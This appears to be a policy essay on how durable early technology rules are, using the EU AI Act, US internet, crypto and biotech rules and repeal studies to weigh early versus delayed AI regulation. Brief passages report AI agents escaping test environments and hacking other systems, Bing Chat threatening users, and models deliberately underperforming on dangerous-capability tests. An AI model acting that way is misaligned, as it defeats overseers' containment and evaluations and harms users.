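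The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but divided general-purpose models into two groups. All developers must document how their models work, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

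The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. This gave companies time to prepare and opponents time to ask for changes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their argument was practical as well as political, because the technical standards for complying with the act were late. The Commission then missed its own deadline for guidance on which uses counted as high-risk. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules.

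In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the act through the *Digital Omnibus*, a package to simplify several digital laws. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to take effect once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. They reached an agreement in May 2026 and adopted the changes in time for the August deadline.

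| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices on chatbots, labels on deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
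| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

Public anger clearly produced one of these changes. Around the start of 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and legislators responded with the new ban on sexual images. The delay to the high-risk rules was a much larger change, and it came from industry pressure, late standards and worry about Europe's economy. Civil society groups protested against the delay, but few voters noticed. The harms those rules cover are harder to recognize than what Grok did, since a job applicant whom a biased program rejects may never learn why.

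Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models last, but those duties started well before the high-risk rules, which made up most of the Commission's 2021 design and have yet to start. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026). Developers had a year to get used to the duties before these powers began. Most of the large ones signed a voluntary code on how to meet the duties, though Meta refused.

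The Commission's new powers may soon face their first serious test. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to such testing. If they are right, the new powers may not cover some of the most dangerous things a model does before its release.

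The AI Act counts as *kept*, very provisionally. The Omnibus left its structure and nearly all its duties in place, and European institutions find it much easier to delay a regulation than to repeal one. A second delay before December 2027 would make it hard not to reclassify the Act as *narrowed in practice*, because the high-risk rules were the main purpose of the original law and companies would by then have gone more than three years without having to follow them.

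## What separates the rules that lasted from those that did not

Seventeen rules from the eight fields can be given an outcome label, though the labels for AI and for Europe's cryptocurrency law are provisional. The fourth column shows the years from adoption until the rule or its subject drew wide public attention. Most of these figures are rough estimates.

| Rule | Legal form | Main authors | Years before salience | Outcome | Main cause |
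|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | US statute | Two members of Congress | 24 | Narrowed in practice | Judges let claims about product design proceed |
| Children's privacy act, COPPA (1998) | US statute with agency rules | Congress and the FTC | About 23 | Kept and added to | Cheap for companies, clear task for the agency |
| EU exemption for hosts (2000) | Directive | EU institutions | Under 20 | Kept and added to | Victims could already get material removed |
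| Net neutrality principles (2005) | Policy statement, then agency rules | FCC | 9 | Reversed back and forth | New majorities reread an unclear statute |
| US biotechnology framework (1986) | White House policy | Federal officials | 14 to StarLink, 26 to the label votes | Kept and added to | Farmers used the crops and the parties agreed |
| EU crop directive (1990) | Directive | Commission's environment department | 6 | Replaced | A scare came before farmers had planted |
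| EU crop directive (2001) | Directive | EU institutions | 0 | Kept and added to | Opponents of the crops could block reform |
| British embryo act (1990) | Statute | Warnock Committee, Parliament | 0 | Kept and added to | Parties left the question to conscience |
| US stem cell funding limit (2001) | Presidential policy | White House | 0 | Reversed back and forth | It depended on the president |
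| FinCEN's money-laundering guidance (2013) | Agency guidance | Treasury officials | 8 | Kept and added to | Police and banks wanted the records |
| New York's cryptocurrency license (2015) | State regulation | State regulator | 6 | Kept and added to | Large exchanges accepted it |
| SEC's treatment of tokens (2017) | Report, staff guidance, lawsuits | SEC | 4 | Reversed back and forth | New leaders could drop it alone |
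| EU cryptocurrency regulation (2023) | Regulation | EU institutions | 0 | Kept | Too recent to say |
| Biden's AI order (2023) | Executive order | White House staff | Not yet salient | Replaced | Change of president |
| Colorado's AI law (2024) | State statute | State legislators | Not yet salient | Replaced | Industry pressure before it took effect |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Regulation | EU institutions | Not yet salient | Kept | Delay was easier than repeal |
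| California's SB 53 (2025) | State statute | Legislators and academics | Not yet salient | Kept | Light duties |

Only nine of the seventeen rules properly test whether early rules last once the public starts to care. Lawmakers adopted four of the others after the subject had drawn wide attention, and the remaining four concern AI, which still matters to too few voters.

Five of those nine rules kept their main effect, about what a coin toss would give. That result doesn't support either of the rival expectations, that early rules reliably gain defenders and last or that they reliably fall. Having more time before the public started to care may help a little. Three of the four rules with the most time lasted, compared with two of the five with the least, but reclassifying a single case would remove most of that difference.

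### How a law keeps or loses its defenders

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that opponents who lose in Congress often regroup and fight again in agencies, courts and state legislatures. Laws last longer when they create groups with a stake in them and weaken the organizations that fought them, or when people or companies make investments that are hard to reverse because they expect the law to continue. He puts less weight on opinion polls taken when a law passes, because ordinary citizens, unlike interest groups, seldom know yet how the law will affect them.

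*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes several ways a program can fail to win the support it needs to last. One is to spread the benefits too thinly. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total. No city got enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and it was merged into another program a few years later.

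Benefits can also come too late to build support for a rule. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the date up to 1940 because support for the program was so shaky. The benefits of Colorado's AI law were also set to start too late.

A reform can also fail to last because it leaves its opponents' institutions in place. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress writes tax bills, and the loopholes came back. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, by contrast, it abolished the board that had protected them from competition, and deregulation lasted.

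Policy feedback can therefore also work against a law, when the law's effects, or what people believe about them, create opponents or drive supporters away. Political scientists call this *self-undermining feedback*. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged the richest recipients up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely told all older people that they would pay the maximum. Even poorer people who stood to gain turned against the law, and Congress repealed it about a year later. The SEC's lawsuits against cryptocurrency exchanges are the clearest example of self-undermining feedback in the table.

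Politicians can use feedback deliberately. Levinson and Sachs point out that a law that strengthens its sponsors' allies or weakens their opponents can entrench a policy without any formal barrier to repeal. It is less clear whether lawmakers can reliably plan this. In *The Quest for Durability*, Jordan and Moore examine the question by comparing three types of EU climate policy: regulatory, voluntary and market-based. Because all three come from one political system, differences in how long they last can't be due to differences between governments. The rules in the table come from several systems, so differences in how long they lasted are harder to explain.

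Jordan and Moore also distinguish the durability of a policy's instruments, such as a particular tax, from that of its goals and results. An instrument may have to change for the goal to survive. They take seriously the idea that an effective policy locks some parts in place and leaves others flexible, but describe it as largely untested.

Culpepper claims that business loses power as public attention to an issue rises, a separate influence from feedback, which concerns who gains or loses. *Frankensteins Bills*, a thesis on French, American and EU laws, offers some support for his claim. Where lobbying was heavier, sections of laws tended to be longer and to stray from the law's stated purpose, but this link disappeared on issues with high public attention. The measure is indirect, since a section may stray for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

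For the rules in the table, Culpepper's claim predicts the direction of change better than it predicts survival. The FCC's rules and Europe's crop rules became stricter while many people were watching. The SEC retreated, and Colorado cut back its AI law, when few people were watching. But the American biotechnology framework, which the industry liked, and FinCEN's guidance, which burdened companies, both survived public attention.

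### How often laws die

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik's summary in the interview, in each of its first ten years a program had about a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15% ended within twenty years. These findings contradict the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's 1976 argument that government activities tend to go on indefinitely, even when an agency closes.

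If the larger of those annual risks stays constant, between a third and two-fifths of programs end or change substantially within a decade. The risk was highest when the party makeup of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the program.

Jordan Ragusa studied landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006 and recorded each time any part of one was later repealed. He reported in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years and then declined. The risk was 25% lower under divided government and 20% lower when the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, which models the termination of government agencies, suggests a reason for the early rise. Ending an agency is costly and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have learned how well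 the agency works.

Ragusa used his estimates to make a forecast about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. He put the chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of the law at 52% if Republicans won only the House that November. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that he had mentioned as a candidate for repeal. The forecast was not very demanding, because repealing any one of the law's provisions, which he estimated at about 1,300, would have fulfilled it.

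Complete or major repeals are much rarer. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 between 1877 and 2012. They used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate when laws are most at risk. The risk was highest when a united party had just returned to power after many years in the minority. Their summary of the work, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after a very long wait. A one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity then roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade. They found the repeals partly by searching old newspapers, so the list can't be used to test whether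 public attention causes repeal.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress is more likely to amend a law written by a diverse coalition than one written by a strong, unified coalition. Patashnik also cites a finding from Ragusa and Birkhead that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to be repealed than laws with support from both. These findings can both be true because a compromise leaves each side with something to adjust, while a party that got nothing wants the whole law gone. Compromises would then tend to be *kept and added to*, and one-party rules *replaced* or *reversed back and forth*, which roughly matches the table.

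These studies all compare laws that differ in many ways besides the one of interest. Zach Freitas-Groff got closer to an experiment in *How long do policy changes matter*. He collected more than 800 state policies that had come within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing in American referendums since 1900. Whether such a policy passes is largely luck, so those that passed and those that failed should otherwise be similar. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed.

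The policies lasted remarkably well, given that nearly half the voters had opposed them. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies created their own support or that people changed their minds about them, which seriously weakens the view that policy feedback explains most durability. He thinks the policies lasted because people lose interest after the vote and nobody reopens the question. Policies that had drawn more news coverage before the election campaign lasted less well, though the difference was modest.

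If he is right that most policies are safe because attention fades after they pass, the nine rules that test the question were unusually vulnerable, because attention to them grew. Feedback may also matter more for these rules than for an average referendum, since few state ballot measures help create an industry, as Section 230 did.

### Seven possible causes

No statute in the table swung back and forth. The three rules that did were all made by a president or an agency, as was Biden's AI order. Being a statute therefore seems to protect a rule from quick reversal. The American biotechnology framework lasted even though it is only a White House policy, but the older statutes beneath it help explain why.

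Legal form determines who can change a rule and how fast, but enough angry voters can overturn even a constitutional rule. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three most prominent American drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. Prohibition was in the Constitution, which is far harder to change than a statute, but it lasted less than fifteen years. The second target was a clause in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to pay a union. That clause is ordinary law and remains in force, although Democratic platforms attacked all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980. The Affordable Care Act, also a statute, survived a repeal drive in 2017.

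*Party division* explains more of the table than anything else when combined with legal form, but it is a poor predictor by itself. Net neutrality, stem cell funding and the SEC's treatment of tokens all changed back and forth because the parties disagreed and each could change the rule alone once it held the presidency. When the parties disagreed about a statute, the text mostly stayed. Section 230 is the worst fit for party division alone, because the parties' opposite complaints helped keep Congress from rewriting it. When the parties did not split, as on children's privacy, money laundering and embryo research in Britain, the rule lasted whatever its form. Colorado's AI law is an exception, because Democrats passed it and later removed most of its substance themselves.

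A rule can also last without *many veto points*. Britain has the fewest of any system in the table, yet its fourteen-day limit has stood for 36 years. Nor does divided power always prevent new laws. *Divided we reform* found that between 1978 and 2010 American states were about 25% more likely to adopt a welfare reform under divided government than under unified government, perhaps because governors and legislators competed to propose one. Veto points can also undermine the rule they protect. Five governments halted Europe's 1990 crop directive in practice by refusing to support new approvals, while its text stayed in force for three more years.

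American technology law also helps to settle the dispute between Hacker's predictions and those of Mahoney and Thelen. When officials or judges have plenty of discretion, Hacker expects conversion, whereas Mahoney and Thelen expect drift. The cases fit Hacker's prediction, since courts converted Section 230, the FCC converted the 1996 definitions and the SEC converted the securities laws. When discretion is narrow, the evidence is more evenly split. COPPA drifted, as Hacker would expect, but the FTC also layered new duties on it, as Mahoney and Thelen would expect.

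*Organized beneficiaries* helped the American biotechnology framework and Europe's 2001 directive last. But Section 230 had some of the richest beneficiaries in history and lost ground anyway. Patashnik's point about irreversible investment can't fully explain the difference, because internet companies had built their businesses around Section 230 at least as much as farmers had built theirs around modified seed. The difference probably depends on where opponents attack. Farmers could defend the framework in Congress, where both parties wanted their votes, while Meta had to defend Section 230 before judges and juries, who don't need campaign money from technology companies.

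The effect of *a visible harm* is hard to predict. After the collapse of FTX, surely the plainest financial harm in any of these cases, regulators became stricter for two years, and then the SEC's rule shifted in the industry's favor. The American framework for modified crops survived StarLink corn, while mad cow disease helped destroy the European one even though it had nothing to do with modified crops. A harm seems most dangerous to a rule that keeps victims from getting a remedy, as Section 230 often did and Europe's exemption for hosts usually did not.

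There is little evidence that early public debate makes rules last. Britain's embryo act followed years of debate, but COPPA followed almost none and has lasted nearly as long. President Bush's stem cell policy followed a loud national argument in 2001 and lasted less than eight years. Debate may still make a rule better or fairer.

Several of the lasting rules had some *room for revision*. The FTC updated its regulations on children's data, FinCEN corrected its own mistake in ten months, and British ministers can add new purposes for embryo research. The net neutrality rules had the most room and did worst, because the FCC could change its answer to the central question as well as the details. This is decent evidence for the combination Jordan and Moore describe, a fixed core with flexible details. The evidence is partly circular, though, because a rule that lasts has more years in which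 to be revised.

### Text, effect and merit

In these cases, the wording of the laws changed less than their effects. Congress left the 1996 definitions alone while net neutrality rules came in and out of force, and it left the 1933 definition of a security alone while the SEC changed its position on tokens. A well-known example from outside technology is the Affordable Care Act. Patashnik notes that the law survived but lost its individual mandate, its tax on expensive health plans and its cost-control board, some of which the law's economists had thought essential.

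A rule's effect can also last longer than its text. California's law preserves most of what the FCC repealed, and Congress wrote the central idea of FinCEN's guidance into a statute. So whether a rule lasted depends on what one considers its main effect. For example, someone who thinks Section 230 exists to protect small forums from lawsuits over users' posts could reasonably say it was kept.

How long a rule lasts does not show whether it is good. The federal guidelines on recombinant DNA improved when NIH relaxed them, and keeping the 1976 precautions for fifty years would have been a heavy burden for very little safety. The Department of Agriculture's 1987 plant-pest test is back in force mainly because a court struck down its replacement, and hardly anyone would design it that way today. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies remain in place or absent for reasons unrelated to what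 voters now want. A rule that ends when a new president takes office may also have been a good one.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven causes, especially because the causes overlap. For example, rules that an agency makes alone are also the most exposed to party conflict.

The cases were also chosen partly because they are famous. Vermeer (2024) acknowledges a similar choice in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, which covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering primarily because influential people had already proposed borrowing from them. Choosing cases this way is sensible for checking an analogy, but it can't show how often rules succeed.

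Rules that nobody argues about tend to be missing from the historical record. In 1984 Congress created a special form of protection for the layout of computer chips, and in 2000 it gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones. Both laws are still in force, and few voters have heard of either. If there are hundreds like them, a typical early rule has a much better than five-in-nine chance of lasting, mainly because the public never starts to care. Freitas-Groff's results suggest this is quite likely.

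A harder problem is that public attention may result from a rule's failure. Section 230 became widely known because it had blocked a lawsuit by trafficked children against Backpage. If bad rules both attract attention and get changed, attention and change will be correlated even if attention has no effect. Ruling this out requires a case where the attention came from something other than the rule. Mad cow disease comes closest, since it frightened Europeans about food for reasons unrelated to the crop directive, and the directive did not last. This is some evidence that attention can end a rule, but it is only one case, and seven governments had already objected to the maize in question.

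The dates of salience are also uncertain. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) notes that greater salience often leads to policy change, but that results may depend on whether researchers measure it by media coverage or by asking people to name the most important issue. The table mixes evidence from campaign speeches, public comments, news coverage and shoppers' behavior. Asking people to name the most important issue is the strictest test, and probably none of the American subjects has ever ranked near the top on it.

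A change of party endangers any rule that one side can undo alone. This is the finding most likely to hold for other cases, because it follows from legal procedure and agrees with what Berry and colleagues and Ragusa and Birkhead found in much larger samples. The warning against counting only repeals should also hold, since the federal programs that Berry and colleagues followed were several times more likely to change or end in a given year than to end outright. The finding that rules are especially vulnerable in their first decade also rests on large samples, though they are all American.

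The evidence for the other patterns is weaker. The claim that party neutrality protected embryo research rests mainly on a comparison of Britain with the United States, and the claim that a scare's timing matters rests on a comparison of Europe with the United States. Perhaps three rules support the claim that a fixed core with flexible details helps a rule last. The figure of five in nine is the least reliable, because a different list of famous technologies could easily produce two in nine or eight in nine.

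## Whether to fix AI rules early

People who want AI rules now and people who would rather wait often agree that early choices are hard to undo. They disagree about whether the industry's political power, the design of the technology, or the law will become difficult to change first. A separate dispute is whether legislators should settle the rules before most voters take an interest or only once voters demand them.

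### A race against the industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulating a new industry as a race between what the government learns and how powerful the industry becomes. Governments mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it. They learn faster as the industry grows, but that growth also brings the industry money, employees and allies. By the time legislators know which rule is right, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its biggest companies used their high market values to spend more on politics in 2024 than any other industry did.

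He also thinks the technology itself can become hard to change. The first companies to succeed are usually the first to gain influence with politicians, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then have a reason to copy those methods, because a better-connected rival could get a different approach regulated out of the market.

In the eight fields, money has mattered less than Callander's model implies. Meta and Google could not keep the full protection of Section 230, and the cryptocurrency industry's main bill failed in the Senate two years after the industry's record spending. The model fits better while legislators are still writing a rule. AI companies helped to defeat California's stricter bill in 2024 and to soften New York's in 2025. Regulators may therefore lose something by waiting, but they still face lobbying if they act early.

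Governor Newsom's academic advisers gave a different reason to act early. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recall that engineers designed the internet's basic protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and infected between 5% and 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers dealt only with the incident and did not change the internet's design. Once the internet became commercial, far more companies and agencies would have had to agree to any change.

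In this example a design became hard to change, not a law, so it resembles Collingridge's dilemma more than the history of Section 230. It is good evidence that waiting can make problems harder to fix, but weaker evidence that legislators in the 1970s would have known what to require. A security rule written for that decade's computers might have worked badly for the later internet.

### The wrong target

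Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025. He worries that premature rules would commit society to an arrangement that nobody wants. His example is open models, which anyone can download and run. They might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and if so, a rule that discouraged them would do great harm. He adds that they may also turn out to be terrible. He thinks people don't yet know enough about the technology or its economics to take big steps.

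In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht reached a similar view from the example of the EU's AI Act, which he said fell behind the technology twice. General-purpose models didn't fit the law's original design. Legislators then added a computing threshold, but it soon became a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers found that a trained model gives much better answers if it computes for longer on each question. Leicht was glad that the US Senate had just rejected a ban on state AI laws, but he admitted that he would not have a strong answer if the government asked him for an ideal comprehensive law.

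The earlier cases support this argument for waiting more than any other. The plant-pest test of 1987 and the minimum age of 13 are still in use, and the EU took eight years to pass a separate law for gene editing after a court ruled that the old law covered it. None of these targets was unreasonable when legislators or officials chose it.

But waiting helps only if the technology starts to change more slowly, and there is little sign that AI will. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting won't by itself produce the missing evidence. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some disasters also give no statistical warning. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed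 nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Tobacco and oil companies also called for more research partly to delay regulation.

Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and Ball has moved closer to their view. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, which mostly requires disclosure, after he saw what the new reasoning models could do. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much early rules should require beyond disclosure.

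### Before the public arrives, or after

Leicht thinks some AI rules should come early, for a political reason. *Seductive Salience* argues that once voters care about some part of AI, politicians connect it to whatever they already campaign on. Support for a rule then depends on unemployment or on anger at big technology companies, and hardly at all on whether the rule is good. This does little damage when the goal is simple. The opponents of the ban on state AI laws ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who fear human extinction, but they only had to agree to oppose it. It does more damage to rules that work only if the details are right, such as safety rules for the most advanced models or an international treaty. Leicht wants to settle those while few voters are paying attention. He concedes that other policies need public pressure, and that large payments to people who lose their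 jobs would never pass without it.

Europe's first crop directive is an example of what he fears, because mad cow disease changed the politics of an unrelated maize. But public attention doesn't always ruin a rule's details. British MPs adopted a precise fourteen-day limit after years of public argument, and the EU wrote its long, technical 2001 directive while shoppers were furious. Both are still in force. The SEC, by contrast, reversed its policy on tokens when few voters were following the subject. Whether a rule lasts seems to depend at least as much on who can change it as on how many people are paying attention.

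Leicht says the democratic objection to his plan keeps him awake at night. He answers that elected officials are entitled to use their term to work out a solution, which voters can then judge. That is reasonable for a rule the next majority could repeal, but much less convincing if the purpose of acting early is to make the rule hard to change, since voters would then be judging a decision they could not easily undo.

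In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public involved as soon as possible. Like Culpepper, they argue that quiet politics favors business, and they call public support "a necessary condition for durable AI governance". In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. The researchers hope that anger over harms such as the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers.

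Their survey measured which messages people preferred, so it doesn't show how many would write to a legislator. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. The researchers also accept that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, or provoke organized opposition. The popular campaign for labels on genetically modified food similarly ended in a weak federal standard. The claim about durability doesn't fit the cases either, since the American rules on children's data, money laundering and biotechnology all lasted without a popular movement behind them.

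Legitimacy is a better argument for involving the public. Rules for a technology that could affect everybody shouldn't rest only on a bargain between companies and specialists, even if the bargain would last. But giving people a say doesn't require a mass campaign. A board of ordinary citizens, like the one that reviewed the gene-splicing rules in Cambridge, could examine a safety rule for AI without turning it into an election issue, though it wouldn't supply the votes to pass the rule over the industry's objections.

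The two strategies may be closer in practice than they look. Neither Leicht nor Trippenbach's group wants a mass movement about extinction. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) advises people who work on advanced AI to build their ideas into laws that voters already want. For instance, a child-safety law could require tests of whether a chatbot deceives or flatters its users, which he thinks would do more good than checking their ages. He expects a short opportunity to legislate, from when the new Congress meets in January 2027 until the presidential primaries approach late that year. He warns that Congress may pass a bad law in that time because legislators will mainly want to be seen acting.

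### What a longer life is worth: an illustration

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when durability is worth having. The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast.

If a rule has the same chance, h, of being overturned each year, it survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t. American federal programs end or change substantially at a rate close to 5% a year. At 5%, a rule has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten years. The presidency changed party five times between 2001 and 2025, so a rule that each new party in the White House undoes has roughly a 20% chance of being overturned each year. At 20%, its chance of surviving ten years is only 11%.

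Over three years the gap is smaller, with 86% of the safer rules and 51% of the riskier ones surviving. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within three years should care less about how long a rule lasts and more about how soon it can start. These figures assume a constant yearly risk, which is a simplification. The risk to an executive order, for example, is fairly low while the president who issued it is in office, but becomes very high on the day a rival takes office.

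Now suppose that a good rule brings a benefit of 1 each year and a bad rule does harm of 2. If p is the probability that the rule is good, its expected value per year is p − 2(1 − p), which equals 3p − 2. This is above zero only when p is more than two-thirds. On average a rule lasts 20 years when h is 5% and 5 years when h is 20%, and the longer life multiplies the harm as well as the benefit:

| Chance that the rule is good | Expected value per year | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
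|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | −1 | −4 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 3.5 | 14 |

On these numbers, locking in a rule for 20 years would be a mistake even when the rule has a 60% chance of being good.

The table's figures apply only if bad rules last as long as good ones. If legislators could spot bad rules and remove them after 5 years on average, while good ones lasted 20, a good rule would do 20 units of good in total and a bad one 10 units of harm. A rule would then be worth passing if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being good. Being able to correct mistakes can therefore matter as much as being right at the start. But the cases give little reason to think that bad rules end sooner. The plant-pest test, for example, is in force again after its replacement ended.

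The same numbers can be used to compare Callander's argument with Ball's. Suppose legislators could pass a rule today that is 75% likely to be good, or wait three years and raise that to 90%. If either rule would last 20 years, waiting raises the expected value from 5 to 14. The industry might be strong enough to block the later rule, but waiting is still better if the chance of passing it is above 5/14, or about 36%. This leaves out harm during the three years. If that harm might be very large or permanent, the advantage of waiting can disappear.

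### Which instruments suit which rules

None of the statutes in these cases was repeatedly reversed, so a statute is the natural choice for a rule that lawmakers are confident about. It is a bad place for a detail such as a computing threshold, because a mistake would be hard to correct. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that polarization has made it harder than ever to pass federal legislation. Congress could instead let an agency update the details, but since the end of *Chevron* it would have to grant this power explicitly. Bommasani and the other California advisers recommend letting officials change what a threshold measures, as well as raise or lower it.

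*Be It Enacted*, a draft federal bill that Ball published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, sets separate thresholds for a developer's research spending and its number of monthly users, and none for computing power. A laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no product would have to explain how it handles extreme risks. The maker of a popular companion chatbot might spend too little for that rule to apply, but it would have to publish how it wants the chatbot to behave, including with children. These thresholds should stay useful longer than one based on computing operations, although a small company with a cheap and dangerous model could fall below both.

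A *standing agency* can employ people who understand the technology. Callander prefers a new agency for AI because companies could otherwise seek out the friendliest existing regulator, and because a new one may be harder for the industry to capture. He asks how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. In 2020, however, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work, even though Congress had not repealed the law that created the bureau.

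Strong agencies bring a different danger, because an office that must approve every new product can become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, note that critics blame the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation more than safety requires. Britain's embryo authority has avoided both problems for 35 years, but it licenses a small number of projects in a field that political parties don't fight over.

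Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress pre-empts state rules, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule and has seldom just banned them. They think the best time to pre-empt is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. Their clearest example is cars. California limited exhaust fumes first, and carmakers asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode the states but let California apply for a waiver. Carmakers could accept two standards, but not many more.

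A ceiling spreads a mistake to every state and prevents comparisons between states that might have revealed it. The California advisers give the example of tobacco. In 1966 the federal government began to require a single mild sentence on cigarette packs, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. The weak federal rules pre-empted state efforts, such as a proposal by South Dakota legislators to require a skull and crossbones. With a floor, state laws remain if the federal rule ends, as California's net neutrality law did. But companies have little reason to support a floor, as with the revised FRONTIER Act.

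A *sunset clause* helps whoever would prefer no rule, because they only have to block the renewal. It therefore helps the states when it applies to a ban on state laws, and the companies when it applies to a safety duty. Ball's bill gets this right because its ban on certain state laws aimed at AI developers, such as those on discrimination and mental health, would expire after three years, while its disclosure duties would be permanent. Ball admits that pre-emption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that they don't agree about AI.

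Sunset clauses are not very reliable. Supporters of AI pre-emption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025) answers that this act was narrow and had an expiry date. But Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. Laws can also expire when hardly anyone wants them to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. A House draft on AI would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

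A *review date* is safer, because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. But nobody can control the result. The European Commission reviewed its first crop directive to make approvals easier, and the law that eventually followed was much stricter.

*Transparency duties* have lasted surprisingly well. Unlike the FCC's bans on blocking and discrimination, its rule that internet providers must disclose how they manage traffic survived the 2014 court ruling and, in altered form, the 2017 repeal. Disclosure is cheap, and it adapts to new technology because companies report whatever they are doing at the time. But it may change little. Leicht points out that it is awkward to tell voters that AI is the riskiest invention in history and then offer them reporting requirements. Companies can also mislead the public, as tobacco companies did when they said the science was uncertain despite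 knowing from their own research that smoking was harmful. For this reason, the California advisers want outside experts to check what AI companies say.

*Conditional rules* pass now but apply only after some event, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. They appeal because legislators can agree on a response before they know when they will need it. Leicht sees two problems. Companies can't plan around a vague condition, and a precise one lets a developer train a model for the test or get it to perform badly on purpose. Politicians also win little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

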